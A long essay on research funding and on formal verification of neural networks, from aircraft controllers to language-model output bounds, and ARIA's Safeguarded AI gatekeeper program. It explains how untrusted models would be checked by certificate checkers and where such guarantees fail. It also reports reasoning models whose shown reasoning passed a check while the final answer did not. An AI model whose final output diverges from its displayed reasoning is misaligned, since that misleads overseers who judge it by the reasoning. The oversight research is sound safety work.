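In the mid-2000s, critics complained that DARPA was serving its customers too closely. Under Anthony Tether, who became director in 2001, the agency began funding sensors and other technology for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. The computer scientists Edward Lazowska and David Patterson argued in *An Endless Frontier Postponed*, a 2005 editorial in *Science*, that DARPA was abandoning the long-term university research that had helped to create the computer industry. Critics particularly objected to reviews every 12 to 18 months at which DARPA could end a project, because research groups that have to show results that soon tend to propose work they already know how to do.

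DARPA's own figures, which it gave to the Senate Armed Services Committee and The New York Times reported in April 2005, confirmed that the money had moved:

| | Fiscal 2001 | Fiscal 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| All DARPA computer science | $546 million | $583 million |
| Universities' part | $214 million | $123 million |
| Universities' share | 39% | 21% |

DARPA offered several explanations. More of its work was classified, which most universities avoid. Some programs had moved from research into development, where companies do more of the work. Congress had also ended some programs that employed university researchers. One of these, Total Information Awareness, had raised privacy objections with its plan to search large collections of data for terrorists.

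These explanations answer part of the complaint. Congress's decision was not DARPA's fault, and a program that reaches development may have succeeded. But the critics were describing something close to a shift toward classified work and development. We can't tell from the figures whether short reviews made the research worse, because they show only who received the money. The critics also belonged to the field that had lost the funding, though that doesn't make them wrong.

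DARPA could still set long-range problems in these years. It ran open contests for self-driving cars, which Bonvillian and colleagues credit with drawing in teams that showed they could combine the necessary technologies. No vehicle finished the first race, in 2004, and five finished the second a year later. Like the Autonomous Land Vehicle's demonstrations, these were public and had fixed dates, but DARPA did not depend on any one team, so a team could try a risky method and fail without endangering the program. Martin Marietta could not take that risk, because the Autonomous Land Vehicle program depended on its vehicle. This suggests that the harm in the 1980s came less from demonstrations themselves than from making a single contractor pass all of them.

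The problem in the funding dispute was probably the customer's short time horizon. The armed services were fighting two wars and had good reason to want equipment soon. DARPA had been through this before with AGILE, a Vietnam-era program that concentrated on near-term solutions. A later director closed it as an embarrassment. Another military customer would probably have had the same priorities in wartime. A better remedy would have been a separate budget for research without a customer, either at DARPA or at a civilian agency such as the National Science Foundation.

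Verification shows why such a budget matters. During the dispute, research groups in France and Australia were working on CompCert and seL4, largely with public money. DARPA later funded HACMS partly because of these projects. HACMS could give researchers 18-month phases and a customer's helicopter because others had already spent years on the parts that could not be done in 18 months.

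## Experiments on neural networks: from aircraft demonstrations to language models

A neural network has no equivalent of the readable code verified in CompCert and seL4. Some of the earliest proofs about realistic networks concerned aircraft, so they are a good test of whether an application with real users produces methods that work elsewhere.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Its developers first stored this advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified aircraft hardware. They tried neural networks as a possible replacement, eventually using an array of 45 that took up less than 3 megabytes.

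Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), six hidden layers of 50 units, and five outputs that score the possible advice. Counting one weight per connection and one constant per unit, the number of parameters is

(5 × 50 + 50) + 5 × (50 × 50 + 50) + (50 × 5 + 5) = 13,305.

Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the inputs vary continuously, so no number of tests can cover them all. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties that each covered a whole region of inputs:

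| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (low scores are better) | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated option | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
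| The advice is consistent within a given region, such as "strong right" for a nearby aircraft approaching from the left (six properties) | 1 each | Four proved, one counterexample, one timeout |

Checking the first property alone took about 110 hours of computing. The single counterexample in the last row revealed a discrepancy between the network and the lookup table that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples in the second row turned out to be acceptable behavior, because the networks are biased toward repeating their previous advice. Recognizing that the fault was in the specification rather than the networks required knowledge of the system.

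Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and Katz and colleagues say that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness. The proofs also cover only the advice and assume correct sensor readings, so they do not show that two aircraft following the advice will avoid colliding.

The aviation setting supplied properties with physical meaning and a lookup table to compare the networks against. It also made the networks easy to verify, because the developers wanted to save memory and lookup time and so built small networks with five inputs each instead of seven. On the helicopter in HACMS, by contrast, the customer's system made the proof harder. A demonstration domain can be both realistic and unusually convenient, and success in such a domain is weaker evidence about other systems.

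ACAS Xu nevertheless became a standard test. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list it as a benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It has 186 combinations of network and property, each with a limit of 116 seconds. In the original experiments, running times ranged from seconds to days. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a paper on verifying image networks, still cites the ACAS Xu result as a sign that the technique has potential for real-world networks.

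### How a verifier covers a region of inputs

Each hidden unit in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies the ReLU function, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. If the sign of every sum were known, the network would reduce to linear equations, which a verifier can solve easily. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of signs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

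Reluplex avoids most of these cases by postponing the choice. It looks for an input that violates the property and allows some units to break the ReLU rule temporarily. It then repairs them one at a time and splits the problem into two cases only when a unit needs repair repeatedly. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to determine the signs of all the others. The running time is still exponential in the worst case, because the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every instance efficiently.

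Most of the leading tools now use bound propagation. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let a tiny network compute

*y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂, *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, *z* = *y*₁ + *y*₂.

The simplest method passes intervals through the network one layer at a time. This gives a range of −2 to 2 for both *y*₁ and *y*₂, and so a range of −4 to 4 for *z*. But *z* equals 2*x*₁, so it always lies between −2 and 2. The computed range is too wide because the method doesn't account for *y*₁ and *y*₂ depending on the same inputs.

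Suppose the property to prove is *z* ≤ 3. The interval bound of 4 is too loose to prove it, so the verifier returns "unknown". A tighter method called CROWN expresses each bound as a linear function of the original inputs. It obtains *z* = 2*x*₁, which proves the property. The other remedy, called branch and bound, is to divide the region. If the verifier treats negative and positive values of *x*₂ separately, the interval method gives an upper bound of 3 in each half, which also proves the property.

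Linear bounds also lose precision at every ReLU whose sign is uncertain. If a unit's input *x* lies between *l* < 0 and *u* > 0, the usual upper bound is the straight line

ReLU(*x*) ≤ *u*(*x* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*).

With *l* = −1 and *u* = 1, the line gives 0.5 at *x* = 0, where the true value is 0. Such errors grow from layer to layer. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used plain intervals for some of the intermediate bounds, the lower bound was off by about 6 in a network labeled as four layers deep and by 792 in a six-layer network.

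The number of inputs is a separate difficulty. Halving the range of each of five inputs produces 32 smaller regions. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each would produce a number of regions with 925 digits. Verifiers are designed to split only where it helps, but they can't always identify where that is. Memory also limits the verification of large networks, since standard tools need the weights and the coefficients of the bounds to fit on one processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin reduced peak memory use by 34 to 39% on wide networks by spreading the weights over two processors, without changing the bounds. This doesn't address the exponential worst case.

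### Boeing's taxiing network

The input problem is much worse when a network takes camera images. Boeing developed an experimental system that uses a network called TaxiNet to keep an aircraft on the center line of a taxiway. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, which dealt with systems that contain learned components, used it as a test problem alongside an underwater vehicle. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes TaxiNet as a 24-layer network that takes a picture and estimates the aircraft's distance from the center line and the angle of its heading, which an ordinary controller then uses to steer.

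Such networks varied in size between studies. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a runway-tracking network with more than two million parameters, provided by industrial collaborators. It takes images of 360 by 200 pixels in three colors, so it has 216,000 inputs, compared with five for ACAS Xu.

Boeing's system met the first test of generalization, that researchers can state the property, because the property applied to the aircraft and not to the image. Nobody had to define what a center line looks like in a photograph. *Assumption Generation* checks two safety properties, provided by the industry partner, that limit the distance and angle according to the dimensions of the taxiway. Seshia and colleagues had recommended this kind of whole-system specification for self-driving cars.

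In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), a team of university and Boeing researchers, used a flight simulator to search for conditions that made the aircraft stray. They found some in which it left the runway entirely. They traced the causes and retrained the network, which removed several kinds of failure. This testing was useful engineering, but it did not prove the property.

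Another group calculated the starting positions from which the aircraft would eventually leave the runway. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) reports that the network sometimes mistook a runway marking for the center line. When the researchers covered the marking with an artificial patch, the aircraft completed the same run successfully. The failure depended on where along the runway the aircraft started, so a test from a different position could easily have missed it.

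A proof about the whole system needs a model of how the runway's appearance becomes an image, and nobody has a complete one. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) identifies this as the main difficulty and simplifies the problem by treating the aircraft's position as one of a limited number of discrete states. *Assumption Generation* instead works out what must be true of the network for the rest of the system to be safe. This gives a clear condition to prove, but someone still has to show that the network meets it.

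A third option is to replace the camera with a second neural network that generates images. One VNN-COMP benchmark does this for an aircraft taxiing controller. The combined network has 203,000 parameters but only four inputs. Two describe the aircraft's position and heading, and two represent changes in the surroundings. A verifier can handle four inputs, but any proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. For example, the proof would not cover a runway marking that the generator never produces.

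The benchmark also checks a different property, whether the network's output stays close to that of a simpler linear model. Its designers needed this step for their own analysis. The property is reasonable to prove, but it is further from what Boeing cared about than whether the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

Boeing was a useful customer because it supplied a problem that did not suit the available methods. Its camera made the demonstration more realistic but weakened the guarantee. The taxiing work is less convincing than ACAS Xu on the third test, whether the assumptions about the environment still hold, but it is more relevant to modern AI.

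### The annual competition

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026, up from the eight teams reported for 2025 in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Each task consists of a network, a region of inputs, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

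The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. In the regular track it proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,182. Vibecheck came second, with a score within 3% of the winner's and no incorrect results. It was "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote the code from people's instructions. Good verifiers have evidently become much easier to write, although their running time is still exponential in the worst case.

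The benchmarks vary a lot in size:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | About 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 |

VGGNet-16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, so researchers now attempt to verify a much wider range of systems. But the properties for VGGNet-16 are less ambitious. They concern small changes to particular pictures, in some cases to a single pixel, while the ACAS Xu properties cover large regions of airspace.

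Training a network to be verifiable can also make it worse at its job. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of networks trained this way to recognize small images. One classified 84% of test images correctly, but the verifier could certify only 66% as both correct and stable under slight changes to the pixels. Another network, for which larger changes were allowed, classified 57% correctly, and the verifier could certify only 35%.

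A neural-network verifier's "proof" can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. Most of the errors came from one unfinished tool, but the winner also had one. In general nobody knows the right answer to a task in advance, so a false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Proofs about seL4 already come with that kind of check, so a neural-network verifier's result usually deserves somewhat less confidence.

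### Why size is only part of the gap

Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight language model (one whose parameters anyone can download), has about 70 billion parameters. The ratio to an ACAS Xu network is

70,000,000,000 ÷ 13,305 ≈ 5.3 million.

For a model with a trillion parameters, the ratio would be about 75 million. The largest image network in the competition is closer in size, but Llama-3.3-70B is still roughly 500 times as large.

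The space of inputs grows even faster. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query a model, without looking inside it, may have to try every prompt in the worst case. It argues that practical verification needs inputs with some structure, such as all sentences that follow a certain pattern. This restriction would exclude most of what people type into a chatbot.

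Better algorithms and more hardware might narrow both gaps, but they would not supply a specification. For ACAS Xu, the property is a set of inequalities about distances, angles, speeds and scores. For an image classifier, researchers mostly use local robustness, which means that the label stays the same if no pixel in a given picture changes by more than *ε*. They can state this property for any classifier without knowing what the classifier is for. But it doesn't guarantee that the label is correct, and it covers only images close to the chosen pictures.

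Nobody can yet state "gives a harmless answer" in either form. The same instructions for handling a chemical may be harmless for one reader and dangerous for another, and the difference may not appear in the prompt. This lack of a specification is one reason some projects verify the software around a model instead.

The safeNLP benchmark shows how far researchers have to simplify a problem to get a property they can prove. It deals with two real concerns, whether a chatbot admits to being a machine and whether it gives harmful medical advice. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. A much smaller network, with 128 hidden units, then sorts the sentences into two classes. The verifier proves that every point in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases gets the same class. The small network's designers suggest using it as a filter for a chatbot, but the proof doesn't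 cover the chatbot's answers or paraphrases that fall outside the box.

### Proofs about transformers

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain an operation that ACAS Xu networks lack. In a step called attention, the network multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, explain why this is hard to bound. If *q* and *k* both lie between −1 and 1, one valid linear bound on their product is

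*qk* ≤ *q* − *k* + 1.

At *q* = 1 and *k* = −1, the true product is −1, but the bound gives 3. A second valid bound, *qk* ≤ −*q* + *k* + 1, is exact at that point but just as loose at the opposite corner. Earlier work by Shi and colleagues always used the same one of these bounds. Liu and colleagues combine the two with a ReLU, which lets them borrow techniques developed for simpler networks.

They tested the method on ten models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, including TinyBERT, a compact language model. The property was again local robustness, here to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. For most tasks the method gave tighter bounds than the earlier one. Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as still "at a very early stage". The work shows that properties can be proved for models that use attention, but the models tested only classify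 sentences and do not generate text.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) proved properties of a tiny transformer that predicts the next token, with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. Its two tasks were to close a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark and to choose the right closing bracket. Each task had only 128 possible inputs, and Somani notes that trying all of them would be enough to confirm that the relevant part of the model (its "circuit") gives the right answers. The formal solver is more useful for the other properties, such as stability under every small change to the model's internal values.

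Somani then moved to a model on the scale of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The original design was too hard to verify, so Somani removed a rescaling step from the network, which barely reduced general performance, and replaced some of its attention with short programs. After these changes, a circuit for closing quotations gave the right answer on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and the checks took 67 seconds in total. But the proof applies only to the modified circuit, to those prompts, and to a choice between two quotation marks. The closely related bracket task needed all 144 of the model's attention heads, so even a small change of task made the method much less efficient.

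*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined two attention heads in the first layer of an unmodified GPT-2. Researchers had identified these heads earlier, and both seemed to do the same job, noticing repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested whether each head would keep attending to the same word when the numbers representing the text changed slightly. At one level of change, they could certify this on every prompt for one head but on only 1.7% of prompts for the other. Ordinary inspection had not revealed this difference.

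For the first layer this is a proof. For deeper layers and for the model as a whole, the method estimates the error from samples and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor, so it could miss a large enough error. The region is also small. Zhang and colleagues usually consider changes only 3 to 7% as large as the smallest step from one token to another, so the region contains no text other than the original. Researchers can learn about the model's mechanism from the certificate, but it gives no protection against a user who rewords a question.

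### Bounds on a language model's answers

The strongest result at a realistic size comes from *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025). A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and therefore to every complete response. BEAVER explores the responses from the most likely downward and applies an automatic check to each finished one, rather than bounding the network's internal calculations.

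Suppose the search has found passing responses to a prompt with a total probability of 0.60 and failing responses with a total of 0.25, leaving 0.15 unresolved. The probability of a passing response must then be between 0.60 and 0.75. These bounds are valid at every stage and can only tighten as the search continues. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt "risky" if the probability of a passing response is below 0.9, so this one already counts as risky.

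The BEAVER paper tested its method on five open-weight models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. It checked whether a response contained a leaked email address, whether code matched known insecure patterns, and whether a separate classifier rated the text as toxic. For Llama-3.3-70B, 155 of 300 coding prompts were certifiably risky, 25 were certifiably safe, and 120 remained undecided. Verifying a prompt took about two minutes. On toxicity, BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method based on random samples.

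This meets the size test far better than any other proof about a neural network described here, but only because each bound covers one exact prompt instead of a range of inputs. Responses were also limited to 16 or 32 tokens, about a sentence or two, and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. A "safe" prompt may still produce a violation up to 10% of the time, far too often for some harms.

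Wadhwa and colleagues also give a guarantee about many prompts, but theirs is statistical. They drew 300 prompts per task at random from a large set of adversarial ones and verified each. They then inferred, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the prompts in the email task were risky for every model. This guarantee depends on the random draw and on the chosen set of prompts, and an attacker can write a prompt that is not in the set. Other methods with statistical guarantees usually sample the responses too, while BEAVER samples only the prompts.

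Each guarantee covers only what its check measures. Wadhwa and colleagues state that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so every evaluation has to use a decidable substitute. The email check is exact because it looks for any of 3,294 known addresses. The toxicity check relies on another neural network, which makes mistakes, so a sound bound on that network's output is not a sound bound on toxicity.

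Another experiment examined two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning sometimes contained draft code that passed the security check, but in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other, the final answer was certifiably risky. A developer who judged the models by their reasoning would have missed the risk.

The three tests of generalization can now be applied with frontier AI as the target:

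| Work | Can its property be stated for a language model's behavior? | Largest size reached | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues, on ACAS Xu | No, the inputs and outputs are physical quantities and turns | 13,305 parameters | Every value in the chosen regions |
| Somani | Yes, but only for choices with a simple rule | GPT-2 scale, modified | A fixed list of prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, but it concerns the model's mechanism | 355 million parameters, partly by sampling | Changes too small to alter a word |
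| Wadhwa and colleagues, single prompts | Yes, if a program can check the response | 70 billion parameters | One prompt at a time |
| Wadhwa and colleagues, many prompts | Yes, with the same condition | 70 billion parameters | A chosen set of prompts, with 95% confidence |

None of these results passes all three tests. BEAVER passes the first for narrow properties and the second for short answers from fairly large models. It fails the third when an attacker can choose the prompt, as is normal for a public chatbot.

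### Did having a customer matter?

Industrial users changed which properties researchers tried to prove. Collins Aerospace, which also took part in the work that followed HACMS, contributed a VNN-COMP benchmark on estimating how long an aircraft component will last. Its properties included local robustness, but also monotonicity, which requires the estimate to move in a consistent direction as an input changes, and rules that the estimate must stay within a given range under given conditions. Collins wanted researchers to work on properties closer to those that certification authorities would require of a learned component. The properties for ACAS Xu and TaxiNet were similarly specific.

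Research teams more often began their benchmarks with a method or an architecture. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven benchmarks in the 2026 competition, including the vision transformers. To make these verifiable, the team reduced the number of layers and attention heads and replaced a standard component with a simpler one. The resulting models classified only about 60% of images correctly. For another benchmark, on networks used inside computer systems, the designers replaced a tree of small networks with one larger network because existing tools could not handle the tree.

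The team made these choices openly and for a reason, and it made the transformer benchmark harder by removing tasks that a basic method could already solve. But a company that needed the original system could have objected that the simplified one was no use to it. Participants vote on which benchmarks count toward the main ranking, so the people who build the tools have a large say in what the tools must do.

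Working with customers did not obviously lead to more general methods, though. Linear bounds and branch and bound work on aircraft controllers, image classifiers and power-grid models, and α,β-CROWN competed on 24 of the regular track's benchmarks. The competition seems to have encouraged this breadth by requiring common file formats and including many different problems. Like DARPA's open races for self-driving cars, it made teams face some tests designed by others. That may do more to make methods general than working with one demanding customer, whose network will always have its own peculiarities.

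Outside organizations had less influence on the work on language models. BEAVER took its three tasks from existing safety benchmarks rather than from an organization about to deploy one of the models. A hospital or a bank could probably improve on these tasks by listing the records that must never appear in a response and the prompts its staff actually use. It would also find the 32-token limit too short for most useful answers. Defining a test for bad advice would be much harder than listing records and prompts.

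## A program that recruited customers and then changed domain: ARIA's Safeguarded AI

Researchers who prove properties of language models have mostly picked their own test problems, but in August 2024 ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI program offered money to organizations that might use its technology as well as to those that would build it. By May 2026 ARIA had canceled the stage in which the potential users might have adopted the technology, and it had moved its demonstrations to cybersecurity, close to a field it had deliberately left out. ARIA explained each decision publicly, so readers can see how a funder chose a demonstration domain and how much customers influenced the choice.

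### The gatekeeper idea

The original plan didn't require anyone to prove that a frontier model is safe. It relied on a "gatekeeper", which ARIA described as an AI system that understands and reduces the safety risks of other AI agents. A capable but untrusted model proposes what to do, and the proposal takes effect only if it comes with a proof that it is safe enough. In outline:

1. Experts in a field, helped by AI, write a world model. This is a mathematical description of the relevant part of the world, such as a power grid, including what they don't know about it.
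2. They write a safety specification, such as a ceiling on the probability of a blackout.
3. An AI system proposes a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation.
4. The AI system also produces a certificate, which is evidence that the policy meets the specification in the world model.
5. A much simpler program checks the certificate and rejects the policy if the check fails.

One type of certificate on which ARIA has funded research is the supermartingale. Suppose the danger is that a hospital runs out of a drug. The certificate gives every state of the supply chain a score *V* that is never negative. Let *V* be 1 at the start and at least 100 whenever the hospital has run out. The checker has to confirm that, under the proposed policy, the expected score never rises from one step to the next:

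E[*V*(next state)] ≤ *V*(current state).

The probability that the hospital ever runs out is then at most 1/100. If it were higher, the cases in which the hospital ran out would alone push the average score above its starting value. Finding a suitable *V* can be very hard, so ARIA wants AI to do it, for example by training a neural network to serve as *V*. Checking a proposed *V* should be much easier.

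The checker calculates the expected score from the world model. If the model underestimates how far demand can jump in an epidemic, the 1% figure is wrong even though the certificate passes every check.

ARIA hoped that this would eventually matter for frontier AI by persuading other people. According to ARIA, the program was meant to show that frontier AI could be economically useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. The applications work was specifically meant to challenge the claim that guaranteed-safe AI adds no economic value beyond ordinary AI. A customer could provide evidence of that value that no laboratory demonstration could, for example if a grid operator switched to a gatekeeper because it worked better.

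### Customers in the 2024 plan

ARIA's 2024 call had one track for product developers and another for customers. Customers would explain their needs, provide data and help establish how well current operations perform, but they did not have to build anything. ARIA planned to spend £5.4 million on about ten pilot projects of 12 to 15 months, followed by a little over £8 million on two to four larger projects. Its most ambitious goal was for an operator to use the result in real operations by 2028.

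ARIA started this work early so that it would learn what industries needed while other teams were still designing the mathematical tools. Each pilot was to produce a series of test problems, from simple to complex, to serve as benchmarks for the whole program. Customers could therefore influence the theory as well as the demonstration.

The weakness was that ARIA would pay the customers. Richardson had treated a customer spending its own money as the sign of a serious transition, and a company that accepts a grant to discuss its needs hasn't shown that it would buy anything. ARIA did require each pilot to work out a credible route to deployment, but a plausible plan is much weaker evidence of commitment than a company's own budget.

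ARIA also set seven criteria for a domain. The right-hand column below applies them to the behavior of a general-purpose language model, which ARIA did not do.

| Criterion | What ARIA wanted | Would a language model's behavior qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Scalability | Problems of one type, from simple to complex | Only for narrow tasks |
| Known in principle | No unsolved science among the main difficulties | No |
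| Predictable in principle | Small differences at the start don't swamp the outcome | Doubtful, since a change of wording can change the answer |
| Need for high trust | Unreliability is holding back the use of AI | Yes |
| Bias | Absent, or a plan to deal with it | Only with a plan |
| Large-scale relevance | Potential value of billions of pounds | Yes |
| Existing baseline | Current methods to compare against | Yes, ordinary safety training and filters |

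The second criterion steered the program away from model behavior before any customer joined. ARIA wanted domains that are hard because "there's just a lot of moving parts", and nobody understands language models well enough to describe their difficulty that way. This was consistent with the gatekeeper idea, which leaves the model untrusted, but it also meant that even a complete success would not have tested a proof about a frontier model.

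The criteria still allowed a wide choice of fields. ARIA listed 20 it was considering, including electricity grids, railway signals, telephone networks, clinical trials, medical devices, water treatment and aircraft. Most are "cyber-physical", meaning that software interacts with a physical or operational process.

ARIA left out verified software because it thought the AI community already saw the field as possible and valuable, and ARIA's mission is to change people's minds about what is possible or valuable. It still considered the field highly suitable for a simplified gatekeeper, because the specification can replace the world model. It invited verified-software companies to suggest physical problems, rather than software problems, just beyond what they could already solve.

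This reason was about persuasion, and a customer would be unlikely to have given it. A water company with insecure control software doesn't care whether AI researchers already believe the software can be verified. A public funder does have good reason to avoid work that others will do anyway. But the excluded field was also the one where researchers could most easily have succeeded, so in 2024 ARIA's interest in changing minds pushed it toward a harder problem.

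### Eighty interviews about drug supplies

Nine teams won funding, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA's example project is SAILS, in which the start-up HASH works on biopharmaceutical supply chains. The domain fits the criteria well because a drug supply chain has many interacting parts but few scientific unknowns. Companies also already plan their stocks, which provides a baseline.

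The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified and validated the applications that looked most promising. The interviews are the clearest sign of customer influence in the program, because a team that had already settled on its problem would not have needed so many.

The effect of the interviews is harder to judge. The best evidence that customers improved the problem would be an idea that the interviewees talked the team out of, or a constraint that made the mathematics harder, but ARIA describes neither. An interview also commits the interviewee to even less than the Air Force's customer memorandum, which needs three signatures. ARIA says the team is working with industrial partners to build and test products, but it doesn't name a company that has put in money or adopted the result.

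### Two cancellations

ARIA's first cut was a planned £18 million grant to one non-profit organization, which would have developed the AI systems that write world models, find certificates and train policies. This work was separate from the program's applications. ARIA had funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing for the grant competition, which closed on October 1, 2025.

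The program then dropped the grant. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview published on November 28, 2025, the program's director, David Dalrymple, said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, and that general-purpose models would probably soon acquire most of the abilities the grant was supposed to produce. Dalrymple had come to think it more likely than not that no team would win, and mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who suggested stopping immediately. The money went to the mathematical tools instead. This was probably the right decision, given how well off-the-shelf models were already writing verified programs.

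The second cut removed the stage that mattered most to customers. ARIA announced in 2026 that it would not go ahead with the second phase of cyber-physical applications. It said the plan had depended on the hypothesis that high-risk "dual-use" AI, which can do both great good and great harm, might not become openly available, and that progress in AI had since proved this hypothesis false.

The hypothesis mattered because a gatekeeper restrains only the people who use it. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a far less risky way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. But a provably safe grid controller does not restrain an attacker who can get an equally capable model without a gatekeeper, and that attacker may well target the grid. This reasoning favors spending the money on defenses. ARIA's related reason, given in its May 2026 thesis, was that timely international agreement on gatekeepers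 had become less likely.

These reasons concern AI and politics, not customers' opinions of the gatekeeper. ARIA did not report whether operators found it useful, affordable or possible to certify. The 2024 plan was to choose second-phase projects based on the pilots' results, but ARIA canceled the second phase while pilots were still running. It let them finish and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress.

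Customers may have influenced the decision in private, since ARIA met every team each quarter. Canceling would have been harder if an operator had been ready to spend its own money on a gatekeeper, but nothing in ARIA's account suggests that any was. When DARPA's director insisted on Air Force support for Have Blue, the Air Force could have stopped the program by refusing. ARIA's customers had no such power, because ARIA had invited them and could change its mind before they had anything to accept or refuse.

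### The move to cybersecurity

Dalrymple's leading idea for a new demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections across the open internet, including some that power grids, water systems and air traffic control once made over dedicated wires. Dalrymple wanted to work in this area because ARIA needed to have an effect sooner and feedback comes faster in information technology. The tools would also help people oversee AI systems that do long research tasks on their own.

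Dalrymple expected AI companies to be interested too, because they need difficult tasks to train new models on. A model also has fewer ways to cheat on a proof than on a set of tests. These companies are real potential users, but they mostly want hard problems with reliable marking, and they could get those without any power station becoming safer.

The £20 million call that followed in May 2026 differed from the first one in almost every respect:

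| | 2024 applications call | 2026 cybersecurity call |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Mostly cyber-physical systems | Security-critical software |
| Teams | About ten pilots, then two to four larger projects | Three to six "blue teams" that build and verify, and one red team |
| Customers | Could apply for funding | A network of contacts that ARIA maintains |
| Choice of problem | Worked out during each pilot, with customers | Revised every eight weeks, with ARIA's approval |
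| Main test | Comparison with existing operations | Attack by the red team |
| Adoption | One operator by 2028, as a stretch goal | A credible route to use, for every team |

As evidence of the need, ARIA cites the AI model Claude Opus 4.6's discovery of 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity. ARIA wants targets that attackers have to get past, or that many other systems depend on. It also wants a meaningful specification, a route to adoption, and follow-on targets that become more ambitious as AI improves. The preference for widely reused components is a good sign for generalization, since a verified encryption library can protect thousands of systems that its developers have never seen.

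ARIA's rules on adoption are strict for a research funder. It rejects teams that have no ambition beyond a prototype, and it may add funding when a result is ready for deployment. If a team hasn't taken steps toward deployment or commercial use within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may reassign the commercial rights or require the team to release the work. Every team must also publish its specifications and proofs so that prospective users can check what they cover.

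Customers have a smaller formal role than before. The stakeholder group includes cybersecurity specialists and operators of critical infrastructure. ARIA says their knowledge is essential for getting specifications right, and that the program's ultimate test is whether they adopt the components. But the program team approves the targets, and no operator has to sign anything before a team starts work.

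ARIA is also testing whether AI can make verification practical at scale, so it warns that proposals in which AI isn't central are unlikely to win. A customer such as a water company would not share that interest, because a proof written by hand would serve it just as well.

### Eight weeks at a time

Each cycle has six weeks of building and verifying, one week of attack, and one week in which the team reviews the attackers' report and agrees on its next target. At most eight cycles fit between September 2026 and November 2027. The aim is to keep adjusting the targets to what AI can do, which is sensible because a plan made in 2024 was out of date by the end of 2025.

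One week is a short time for an attack. In DARPA's helicopter program, the attackers spent six weeks on the first version of the quadcopter. ARIA's red team can watch each system during construction and is expected to use AI, but it has to deal with several blue teams at once.

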